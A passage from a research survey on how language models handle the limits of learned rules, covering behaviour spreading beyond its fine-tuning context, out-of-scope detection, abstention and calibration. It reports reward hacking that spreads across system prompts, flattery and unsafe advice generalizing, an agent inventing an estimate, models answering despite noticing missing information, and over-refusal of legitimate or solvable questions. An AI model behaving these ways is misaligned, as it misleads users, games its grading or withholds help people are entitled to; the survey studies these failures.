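| GPT-4o mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |

The models followed the restriction for familiar words but not for invented ones, although they could sort the invented adjectives into the two types almost perfectly when asked. This resembles a physics model that can state a formula but doesn't use it. The comparison with people is loose because people produced sentences freely, while the models chose between two. GPT-5.4's 10-point difference in the wrong direction also amounts to just four items out of 40. Still, no model came near the 26-point difference found in people.

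These results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, because a model may learn which verbs resist a form without generalizing to new words of the same type. A result from Wang and coauthors (2026), summarized by Bonial and colleagues, is harder to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' findings. That experiment controlled the training data from the start and removed sentences like "she made it disappear" for verbs that can't take an object. If such sentences preempt "she disappeared it", removing them should make the error more likely, but it made the error less likely, as though the model had treated the competitor as evidence that the other form was possible too. Guo and colleagues regard training from the start as the stronger test of how a model first acquires a restriction. Their own experiment therefore shows that a small model's existing preferences respond to a competitor's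 frequency, but not that models originally learn their limits this way.

### Behavior that spreads beyond its training context

Companies and researchers often fine-tune a model under one fixed system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. The new behavior sometimes appears only under that prompt and sometimes under every prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it presents without special instructions, also influences its behavior in every other role. If so, training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default should change the model's behavior under every prompt, while training under a prompt for a distinctive character should change it only under that prompt.

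They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviors under 15 system prompts each, for 120 fine-tuned models in all. The behaviors included mentioning goblins and *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of solving the task. For each model they computed

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

leaving out prompts that ask for the behavior. When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others, for a narrowness of 16.6 points.

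Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state without a system prompt. Behavior learned under more distant prompts tended to be narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama. They also changed the distance directly by training Qwen3-4B to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. Reward hacking later learned under that prompt spread completely, and its narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1.

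A simpler explanation, which does not require a shared persona, may fit the same results. If two prompts produce nearly the same internal activity, the model has little basis for telling them apart, so whatever it learns under one will appear under the other.

Alongside the goblin examples, Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on its own original responses to requests without a system prompt. Goblins then appeared in 62.7% of responses under the training prompt but only 4.0% under others, including prompts absent from both kinds of training. In effect, the model learned from the extra examples where the new behavior should stop, and it applied that limit to new prompts. The broad spread without them therefore reflects the choice of examples more than any inability to learn a boundary.

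A related method also worked in reinforcement learning. It cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept most of the accuracy gain. But the hacking also disappeared under the training prompt, so this model had not learned to limit hacking to that prompt.

#### From one subject to another

Behavior can also spread between subjects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they did so on others, such as home repairs. Across models and training settings, the two rates were related by

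Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching point on a bell curve, and α and β are constants for each pair of subjects. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so it reduced the spread only by weakening the behavior on the trained subject too. Changing which part of the network learned did alter the line. From medicine to home repairs, the slope β was 0.63 when only the first three layers learned and 0.37 when only the last three did.

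Excessive flattery spread even more widely. Models trained to flatter people who asked legal questions also flattered people who asked about finance, security and sports, about as often. The legal examples gave no indication that the model should behave differently on other subjects, so a model that flatters everyone has arguably learned the simplest rule that fits them.

How far a behavior spreads can also depend on training before the experiment. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues wrote documents about fictitious characters with two unrelated traits. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone produced neither trait. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on only a character's first trait, the second appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to questions designed to reveal it. Models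 that had not seen the documents never showed the second trait after the same fine-tuning. Training on a similar trait that was not in the documents, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, brought out the second trait in at most 10% of responses, so the effect was not due to fine-tuning in general.

This limits the main advantage of teaching a rule. Friedman and colleagues knew all of BabyBERTa's training data, but an experimenter who fine-tunes an existing model knows only the last part of its training. Fine-tuning on the same examples can change behavior beyond those examples in one model but not in another, because of earlier training documents that the experimenter has never read.

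#### What the spread can show

When a behavior appears outside its training context, the training has changed more than the examples required, which matters for safety whatever the reason. It doesn't show that the model overlooked a boundary, because the examples may not have contained one. A behavior that stays within its training context doesn't show that the model recognized a boundary either. A model that mentions goblins only under one prompt may be responding to a single word in that prompt, and might mention them under any other prompt that contains the word.

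Experimenters would get better evidence by training a model on examples from both sides of a stated boundary, then testing it on new cases where familiar cues conflict with the actual condition.

### When the prompt states the scope

*Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) avoids the problem of an unstated scope by putting the full policy, with worked examples, in every prompt. The model manages prepared actions in simulated purchasing, such as placing an order. Each action depends on certain facts and permissions. If a required fact turns out to be false, the model should withdraw the actions that depend on it, but an action with a backup should still go ahead as long as the backup holds.

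Abouzahra fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 3,000 scenarios. No action in the original set had backup support, so the rule "withdraw any action whose supporting fact fails" fit the examples as well as the real policy did. The model trained on this set overextended the simpler rule, wrongly withdrawing 26 of 34 actions that still had support, even though its prompt stated the exception. Three models trained on an enriched set that included backups each wrongly withdrew at most one.

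Without this fine-tuning, the same base model made no such errors, but only because it hardly withdrew anything, making 5% or fewer of the required withdrawals. It would have ranked first on a test with only the 34 backed-up actions.

The enriched set also differed in several other ways, and Abouzahra trained each model only once. An earlier round with different settings also produced the error, in 15 and 16 of 34 cases, so the error is probably not due to chance in one run. That round had no enriched counterpart, so the effect of the backups themselves is less certain.

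A second matched test uses permissions. When someone loses a permission, a label in the scenario determines which permissions derived from it lapse and which remain valid. The enriched set included both kinds. The last column below is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, where any failure to keep a valid action counts as a false alarm. A model that ignored the label would score about zero.

| Training | Withdrew invalid actions | Kept valid actions | Difference |
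|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 13 of 55 | 12 of 18 | −10 points |
| Enriched set, policy only | 26 of 55 | 9 of 18 | −3 points |
| Enriched set, with a checklist | 41 of 55 | 6 of 18 | +8 points |
| Enriched set, with a named checklist | 36 of 55 | 9 of 18 | +15 points |

The enriched models withdrew more of everything. On a second group of test scenarios, the difference was between −7 and +9 points for all four models. These figures are rough because there were so few valid actions, but they are little evidence that any model had learned what the label meant. Examples on both sides of the boundary were apparently enough to teach the boundary for backups but not for permissions.

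Overall agreement with the policy hides this, since Abouzahra found that it rose from about 50% before fine-tuning to between 77% and 92% after. It also hides that the models got worse at following one rule. The policy forbids carrying out certain pairs of actions in full and requires the model to scale back the second one. Neither training set contained such a pair. Across the two groups of test scenarios, the base model scaled back the right action in 20 of 40 cases, and the fine-tuned models did so in between 0 and 9. The base model ran at lower numerical precision, which makes the comparison imperfect but would more likely have hurt the base model than helped it.

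## Questions outside a model's scope, and declining to answer

A model should decline to answer when a question lacks a fact needed to answer it or asks for something outside the model's intended scope.

Developers of dialogue systems met this problem early because their systems handle a fixed list of requests and users ask for other things. CLINC150, a test that Stefan Larson and colleagues introduced in 2019, covers 150 kinds of request in ten domains and includes messages that fit none of them. The system must match each message to one of these kinds or label it *out of scope*.

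### Scoring a detector

Suppose a bank's assistant can report a balance, move money between open accounts and replace a lost card. A detector gives each message a score, and a higher score means that the message is more likely to be out of scope. These messages and scores are invented:

| Message | Out of scope? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | Yes | 0.9 |
| Should I buy shares or bonds? | Yes | 0.7 |
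| My card isn't in my wallet. What now? | No | 0.6 |
| Can I afford a $40 dinner? | No | 0.5 |
| Move $50 from the account I closed last week. | Yes | 0.4 |
| Move $50 to my savings. | No | 0.2 |
| What's my balance? | No | 0.1 |

*Recall*, or the hit rate, is the share of out-of-scope messages that the detector flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are out of scope. If the detector flags every message scoring above 0.65, it catches two of the three out-of-scope messages and flags nothing else, so recall is 67% and precision is 100%. If it flags every message scoring above 0.3, it catches all three but also flags two ordinary requests, so recall is 100% and precision is 60%.

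The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves. The *area under the ROC curve* summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a random out-of-scope message scores higher than a random in-scope one. Here the out-of-scope message scores higher in 10 of the 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, so the area is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high value means that some cut-off would work well, but the system may be using a different one.

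Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, on CLINC150. They gave Claude the list of requests in its prompt but no examples, and trained RoBERTa on 15,250 labeled messages. The precision figures below are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

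| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on out-of-scope messages | 85.6% | 58.1% |
| Precision | about 84% | about 98% |
| In-scope messages matched correctly | 89.2% | 96.0% |
| All messages handled correctly | 88.5% | 89.1% |

Claude caught far more of the 1,000 out-of-scope messages, but it also rejected about 160 of the 4,500 legitimate ones, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. Which system is better depends on how often users send out-of-scope messages. If 1% of 10,000 messages were out of scope, Claude would catch 86 of those 100 and wrongly reject about 350 legitimate requests, while RoBERTa would catch 58 and wrongly reject about 24.

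A system can also achieve high recall by rejecting nearly everything. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier method that caught 95% of out-of-scope messages to an online gaming company's chatbot but handled only 41% of legitimate ones correctly. It still had a better F1 score than the paper's own, more balanced method, because about 68% of the test messages were out of scope. On that test, a system that rejected every message would have 100% recall and about 68% precision.

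### Unrelated, related, and on topic but broken

The three out-of-scope messages to the bank differ in how far they fall outside what the assistant covers. The message about the capital of Peru has nothing to do with banking. The one about shares and bonds concerns a related subject that the assistant doesn't cover. The transfer from a closed account is an ordinary banking request, but the usual procedure requires an open account. Of the three, this request is the most similar to using a formula outside its valid range.

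Out-of-scope requests are usually harder to catch when they are near the boundary of a model's scope. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) separates out-of-scope requests within a chatbot's domain from those outside it, and treats those outside it as relatively easy to catch. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a detector based on a model's internal activity. The detector fails on CLINC150, where supported and unsupported requests can differ only slightly in meaning.

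An agent can be asked a question it has no information about while doing a task. In an example from *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to ask a colleague to approve the deletion of some code repositories. When the colleague asked such a question, the agent made up an estimate of "1-2 weeks".

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well models keep to a narrow remit. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, that set out what each should answer and what it must refuse. Each assistant then received legitimate questions, plainly unrelated exam questions, and the same exam questions reworded by another model to look like part of the assistant's job. These are some of the results in English:

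| Model | Accepted legitimate questions | Refused unrelated questions | Refused disguised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

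How often a model refused unrelated questions was a poor predictor of how often it refused disguised ones. Models that refused at least 94% of the unrelated questions refused between 16% and 99% of the disguised ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused far more of the disguised questions than the unrelated ones. GPT-4o mini had high refusal rates on both kinds, but it also refused about a third of the legitimate questions.

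The disguise seems to cause much of the problem. When Lei and colleagues told models to restate the question in its simplest form before responding, refusal of disguised questions rose from 28% to 75% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 63% to 75% for GPT-5. Acceptance of legitimate questions fell by 4 percentage points for Phi-4 and by less than 1 point for GPT-5.

Lei and colleagues also report that reasoning makes models more likely to accept out-of-scope questions, especially disguised ones, but their figures only partly support this. Across the seven sizes of Qwen3 they tested with and without thinking, average refusal of unrelated questions fell from 70% without thinking to 50% with it. Average refusal of disguised questions rose from 17% to 23%, because two of the sizes improved a great deal.

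A disguised exam question is still unrelated to the assistant's job, so OffTopicEval doesn't test the closest distance, where the topic is right but a condition fails. No study here tests the same models at all three distances, but some models appear in separate tests. GPT-5 refused 98% of the unrelated questions and 63% of the disguised ones. In MedEinst, where one finding changes the diagnosis, it was right on only 29% of the altered cases whose originals it had diagnosed correctly. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B refused 99% of unrelated questions, yet it lost 31 points in the atmospheric-science study when the standard formula stopped holding. The comparison is loose because MedEinst and the atmospheric-science study call for a different answer instead of a refusal. Still, these results give no reason to treat a model's refusal of off-topic questions as evidence that it checks conditions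 within a topic.

### Questions that nobody could answer as posed

"My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" is a sensible question, but the answer depends on the dog's weight. It comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, who combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions fall into six groups:

- The answer is unknown to anyone.
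- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer has changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background information lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

A smaller model judged whether each response was an abstention, which included asking for clarification, expressing uncertainty and answering only part of the question. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

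Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1. Recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer, ranged from near-perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to near zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. This fits the pattern that questions far outside a model's scope are easier to recognize, since a question nobody can answer stands out more than an ordinary medical question with a detail missing. Larger versions of Meta's Llama did hardly any better than smaller ones.

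Reasoning training lowered abstention by an average of 24% across two pairs of models, each consisting of a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built from. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Reasoning training probably reduces abstention because it rewards correct final answers on problems that all have one.

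Newer open models show the same effect. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3.1 32B. They used questions from AbstentionBench and school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. The reasoning versions were less reliable at abstaining than at answering, while most of the ordinary versions were more reliable at abstaining. The reasoning versions also did worse than the 83 people in a small comparison study. None of these models has more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

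### Recognizing the gap and answering anyway

In one problem, a payphone call lasts 36 minutes and the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the rate for the first sixteen minutes is missing. Li and Gu (2026) report in *AbstentionOPSD* that reasoning models often point this out within a few sentences, then assume a rate and give an exact price. When Qwen3-4B explicitly identified a missing premise, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

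In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether models recognize that a question lacks necessary information and whether they then abstain. Before special training, the tested models abstained on only 19% to 41% of such questions. Reinforcement learning on these questions raised abstention by Qwen3-30B from 21% to 64%. The trained model noted in its written reasoning that information was missing in 78% of cases, so in about 14% of all cases it noted this and still answered. A second method required the model to declare each question answerable or unanswerable before starting to solve it, and to stop if it was unanswerable. With this method, the model abstained nearly every time it recognized that information was missing.

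#### Reading a sign of unsolvability inside the model

A model's written reasoning may leave out something the model has registered. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, therefore examined the internal activity of five open reasoning models with a *probe*, a simple classifier meant to read one piece of information from a network's activity.

At each word, a layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, x. The probe has one weight for each number. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

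p(unanswerable) = σ(θ · x)

where θ is the list of weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers took 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable mathematics problems, recorded the activity at 1,000 points in the model's reasoning on each problem, and adjusted the weights until the probe separated the two kinds as well as it could. On new problems, they averaged the probabilities up to a given point and called the problem unanswerable if the average exceeded 0.5. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and passed 80% by the end for most of the models. Yet on a test with the same kind of problems, the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable ones, although the prompt told them to say "I don't know" when information was missing.

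Liu and colleagues conclude that the models know a problem is unanswerable but fail to act on it. The probe doesn't prove this, because it shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with unsolvability. By the end of its reasoning, a model may have written "the problem lacks sufficient information" several times, and the probe could be picking up traces of those sentences. The edits that made the problems unsolvable may also have left telltale wording. The probe's 80% accuracy is measured over all problems, whereas the conclusion concerns only those where the model failed to abstain. A stronger test would change the model's activity along the probe's direction and check whether the model then abstained more or less often.

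In a second experiment, the models were interrupted partway through failed attempts and asked for an answer. On more than half of the problems where the model had been repeating the same reasoning, it correctly answered "I don't know" at some interruption. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason. But that question revealed that the problem was unanswerable, and the models were not asked the same question about answerable problems, for which they might also have found reasons.

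The probe is useful even if it is unclear what it measures. Liu and colleagues used it to monitor the model's reasoning and nudge the model toward abstaining when the probe's signal was strong. Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose from 47% to 75%, while its accuracy on answerable problems stayed at about 61%.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the first mention of missing information came within roughly the first quarter of a model's reasoning. The rest was mostly wasted, and may have given the model more chances to talk itself into an answer. They trained four reasoning models with a reward for stopping sooner:

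reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then correctly abstains, the last term is 0.5 × 30/40 and the reward is 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12 instead, the reward is 0.917.

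The new reward improved abstention by about 15 to 18 percentage points on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. Two simpler rewards also improved abstention. Rewarding only correctness lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 2 points, and rewarding correctness with a length penalty lowered it by 9. So the gain in abstention doesn't depend on rewarding efficiency. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and rewarding the model for abstaining on them may explain most of the gain. The new reward's advantage is that it shortens reasoning with little loss of accuracy.

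Li and Gu used only the payphone problem to train a model to respond, without any special instruction, as a copy of itself did when told to abstain on unanswerable questions. After ten rounds of training, Qwen3-4B abstained on 86% of unanswerable test questions, up from 47%. On answerable questions, its abstention rate rose from zero to 3.2% and its accuracy fell from 91% to 87%.

When the researchers restored the opening rate and trained on that version instead, abstention did not improve. They take this as evidence that the missing premise is what matters. But training on a different answerable arithmetic problem raised abstention to 61%, and two unanswerable problems from the bottom of their ranking barely raised it. A missing premise therefore seems to help, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

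### Why each unanswerable question needs an answerable twin

Matched pairs show whether a model declines every question. Each pair contains an unanswerable question and a similar question that can be answered, and declining the answerable one counts as a false alarm.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 194 such pairs from research on the Arctic. Each question has four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". One version of the question includes the right answer, which the other version replaces with a wrong one. The table covers five of the eight models, and its first column is calculated from the published scores.

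| Model | Chose the right answer when present | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | about 34% | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 44% | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 40% | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 56% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 points |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | about 58% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 points |

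Most of the difference between Astra and Sol on the unanswerable questions comes from Astra's greater general readiness to abstain, as comparison with the answerable twins shows. Without the twins, Astra would look excellent at detecting unanswerable questions and Sol would look hopeless. Averaged over all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable.

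A model that doesn't know the finding has good reason to abstain, even when the right answer is listed. Astra seems to have abstained sensibly, since it was right about 92% of the time when it chose an answer from such a list. But ignorance doesn't explain the small differences. Sol picked the right answer to more than half of the questions, but when that answer was removed, it nearly always picked a wrong one. It may have been choosing the most plausible option each time without checking whether any was true. Some of the questions may also be faulty, because language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

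### When abstaining is the wrong response

When a rule no longer applies, a model can often give a more useful answer than "I don't know". For example, a doubling of carbon dioxide is outside the straight-line rule's range, but the model can use the logarithmic rule instead. If it declines to answer, it has recognized the boundary but hasn't given the user an answer that was available.

A question with a missing fact often still has a partial answer. If a payphone call's opening rate is missing but the last 20 minutes cost $4, a model can say that the total is $4 plus sixteen times the opening rate. If a dog's weight is missing, it can give the dose as 5 milligrams per kilogram. Kirichenko and colleagues count partial answers as abstentions, so their scores don't distinguish them from refusals that give no information.

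Tests of abstention usually pair questions that the familiar method can answer with questions that have no answer. They leave out the case where the familiar method fails and another one works. The atmospheric-science problems have the opposite limitation, since each supplies everything that the replacement formula needs. The melting snow problem could combine the two designs:

| Snow temperature | Mass of the snowpack | Right response |
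|---|---|---|
| −0.5 °C | Given | 38.4 mm, which the standard formula nearly matches |
| −10 °C | Given | 28.2 mm, from the corrected formula |
| −10 °C | Not given | Ask for the mass, or give the answer as 38.9 − 0.063 × mass |

A model that applies the standard formula everywhere gets only the first version right, and a model that always abstains gets only the last. A model that abstains whenever the standard formula fails gets both of those right and the middle version wrong, so a test without the middle version would give it a perfect score.

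## Whether confidence falls where the rule fails

Even when its formula may no longer hold, a model can give an answer with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Someone who reads "38.9 mm, about 20% sure" knows to check the figure. But the confidence estimate helps only if it falls where the model starts making mistakes and stays high where the rule still works.

### Scoring confidence

The most common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, an experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

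ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b of the n answers fall in bin b. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The gaps are 10 points and 0 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points, or 0.06.

The *Brier score* compares each answer's confidence with its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

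Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the ECE. If a model has a probability q of being right and states a confidence p, its expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. A model therefore gets its best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right on each question. It can reach an ECE of zero without doing this, by stating its overall accuracy every time.

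### How pooled scores mislead

Suppose a test has 80 inside cases and 20 outside cases, and a model states 80% confidence on all of them.

| | Inside | Outside | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −15 points | +60 points | 0 points |
| Brier score | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

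All the answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero. Yet the model is 15 points underconfident on cases inside the rule's range and 60 points overconfident on those outside it. These errors cancel because the test has 80 inside cases and 20 outside cases, and 80 × 15 equals 20 × 60. With 50 cases of each kind, the same model would be right 57.5% of the time and have an ECE of 22.5 points. The pooled score therefore also depends on the proportion of outside cases in the test.

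A second model could get the same answers right but state 95% confidence on inside cases and 20% on outside cases. Its pooled ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would be 0.07 instead of 0.16. Its area under the ROC curve, here the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, would be 0.88 instead of 0.5. These measures separate the two models, but a reader still can't tell from a pooled Brier score of 0.16 that the problem is in the outside cases.

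In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems to give calibrated confidence and compared several training methods. One method, CoCA-lite, produced a 30-billion-parameter model very close to the invented one. On new mathematics problems, its ECE was only 0.023, but its area under the ROC curve was 0.508, barely better than guessing. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy and ECE.

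| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (mathematics) | 82.8% | 0.023 | about 80% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 61.4% | 0.190 | about 80% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 62.1% | 0.183 | about 80% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 4.9% | 0.756 | about 80% |

The model apparently gave a confidence of about 80% regardless of the question. This looked like excellent calibration on mathematics because the model happened to be right about 80% of the time there.

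Even when a model's confidence varies, it can be too low on some problems and too high on others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a model trained with a reward for calibrated confidence. The model was underconfident on MATH-500, an easier set of problems, and overconfident by 23 to 52 points on three harder sets.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

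To measure a model's confidence, researchers usually look at the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, ask it to state a number, or have it answer repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared all three methods on nine reasoning models with at most 14 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and factual questions.

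| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated number | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Agreement across runs did best by a wide margin, but it is a poor way to detect a misapplied rule. A model that always multiplies by the slope will answer 5.35 to the carbon dioxide problem in every run, so its answers will agree perfectly even though they are all wrong. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits this weakness when a model is consistently wrong.

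Such errors are common in at least one set of factual questions. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), 68.4% of the confident errors by models with the usual chat training were rigid, meaning that the model kept giving the same invented name when it answered ten more times. Variation in meaning across repeated answers distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well in models without that training (an area of 0.78) but hardly at all in models with it (0.51). Zollo and colleagues' figure of 0.836 comes from other models and questions, so agreement may be a good signal on average and still fail on the errors that matter here.

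Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers also takes a lot of computation. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) a model had to produce before a confidence figure was available. On mathematics problems, voting among repeated answers took about 9,500 tokens, stating a number after a single answer took 840, and stating one before answering took 10.

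A model's stated confidence is easy to collect but may hardly change even when its answers do. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that read both text and images, challenging their first answers and asking them to answer again. Many answers changed, and three identical assertions could be enough to make a model abandon a correct answer. Yet no model's average confidence moved by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1.

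### Following confidence across a boundary

As the worked example shows, a test must first report accuracy and calibration separately for inside and outside cases. Accuracy is needed because a model can become well calibrated by getting worse at the task. When Li and colleagues trained a model for accuracy and then for calibrated confidence alone, it learned to refuse solvable problems and report almost no confidence. When asked for the x that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel (the answer is −2), it requested more context and stated a confidence of 0.3%.

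A test should also check whether the model is more confident in cases inside the rule's boundary than in cases outside it. With matched pairs, the experimenter can easily calculate the percentage of pairs in which the model is more confident about the inside version, counting ties as half. A model that ignores the boundary would score about 50%. Comparing within pairs also removes differences between topics. A model may be more confident about snow than about aerosols, and ranking all the cases together would mix that difference with the effect of the boundary.

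A low score on this ranking isn't always bad, however, because confidence should fall only as much as accuracy does. A model that uses the logarithm for carbon dioxide is right on both sides of the boundary, so its confidence needn't be lower for a doubling.

It would also help to report confidence on the wrong outside answers that equal the default answer. If the model did not detect the change, it should be about as confident in them as in its inside answers. If it detected the change but had no replacement formula, its confidence should be lower.

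#### Moving one quantity gradually

A graded test would include the cases near the boundary that most tests omit. In the carbon dioxide problem, it would keep the starting concentration at 280 parts per million and raise the final concentration in steps from 290 to 560. If the grader accepts answers within 5%, the straight line gives acceptable answers only up to about 308 parts per million. A model that always uses the straight line would therefore go from always right to always wrong at about 308, and ideally its confidence would drop there too.

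If confidence dropped only at 500, the model might be reacting to the size of the number rather than to the limit of the approximation. The experimenter could check by repeating the series with the logarithmic formula in the prompt. That formula works at every step, so any remaining drop in confidence must have another cause, such as the size of the number.

Stated confidence is a coarse measure because models often give round numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidence figures from chat models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. Detecting a gradual decline in confidence would therefore take many runs at each step toward the point where the rule fails.

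#### The closest existing experiments

A brief search found no study that measured confidence on matched pairs across a rule's boundary, with either fixed cases or a gradual series. Ran and colleagues have suitable pairs but asked only for yes-or-no judgements of a formula's validity.

The closest paired data come from *HLE-Verified* (2026), which corrected faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. It then compared each model's confidence on the original and repaired versions. Average confidence consistently rose after the repair when the question's wording had been faulty. The average change over the whole exam was close to zero because most questions had stayed the same, so this is another effect hidden by pooling.

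So a model's stated confidence can change when a single condition changes. But these faults included missing conditions, ambiguities and contradictions, which can make a question read oddly. A problem about snow at −10 °C reads as naturally as one about snow at −0.5 °C, so a model that reports less confidence on a garbled question may not do so when it applies its formula to cold snow.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* comes closest to the graded design. One of its question sets has four levels of difficulty, defined by how close an answer must be to count as right. This shows how confidence responds to stricter grading, but no rule stops holding as the difficulty increases.

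### Calibration on shifted data

Much more work exists on *shifted data*, meaning test cases that differ from those used to train or calibrate a model. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty on such data. They tested classifiers of images, text and advertising data, and distorted two of the image collections in 16 ways, including blur, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, whatever the method.

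They paid particular attention to *temperature scaling*, a standard way to correct overconfidence after training. A classifier gives each possible answer i a score z_i, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number T before turning them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

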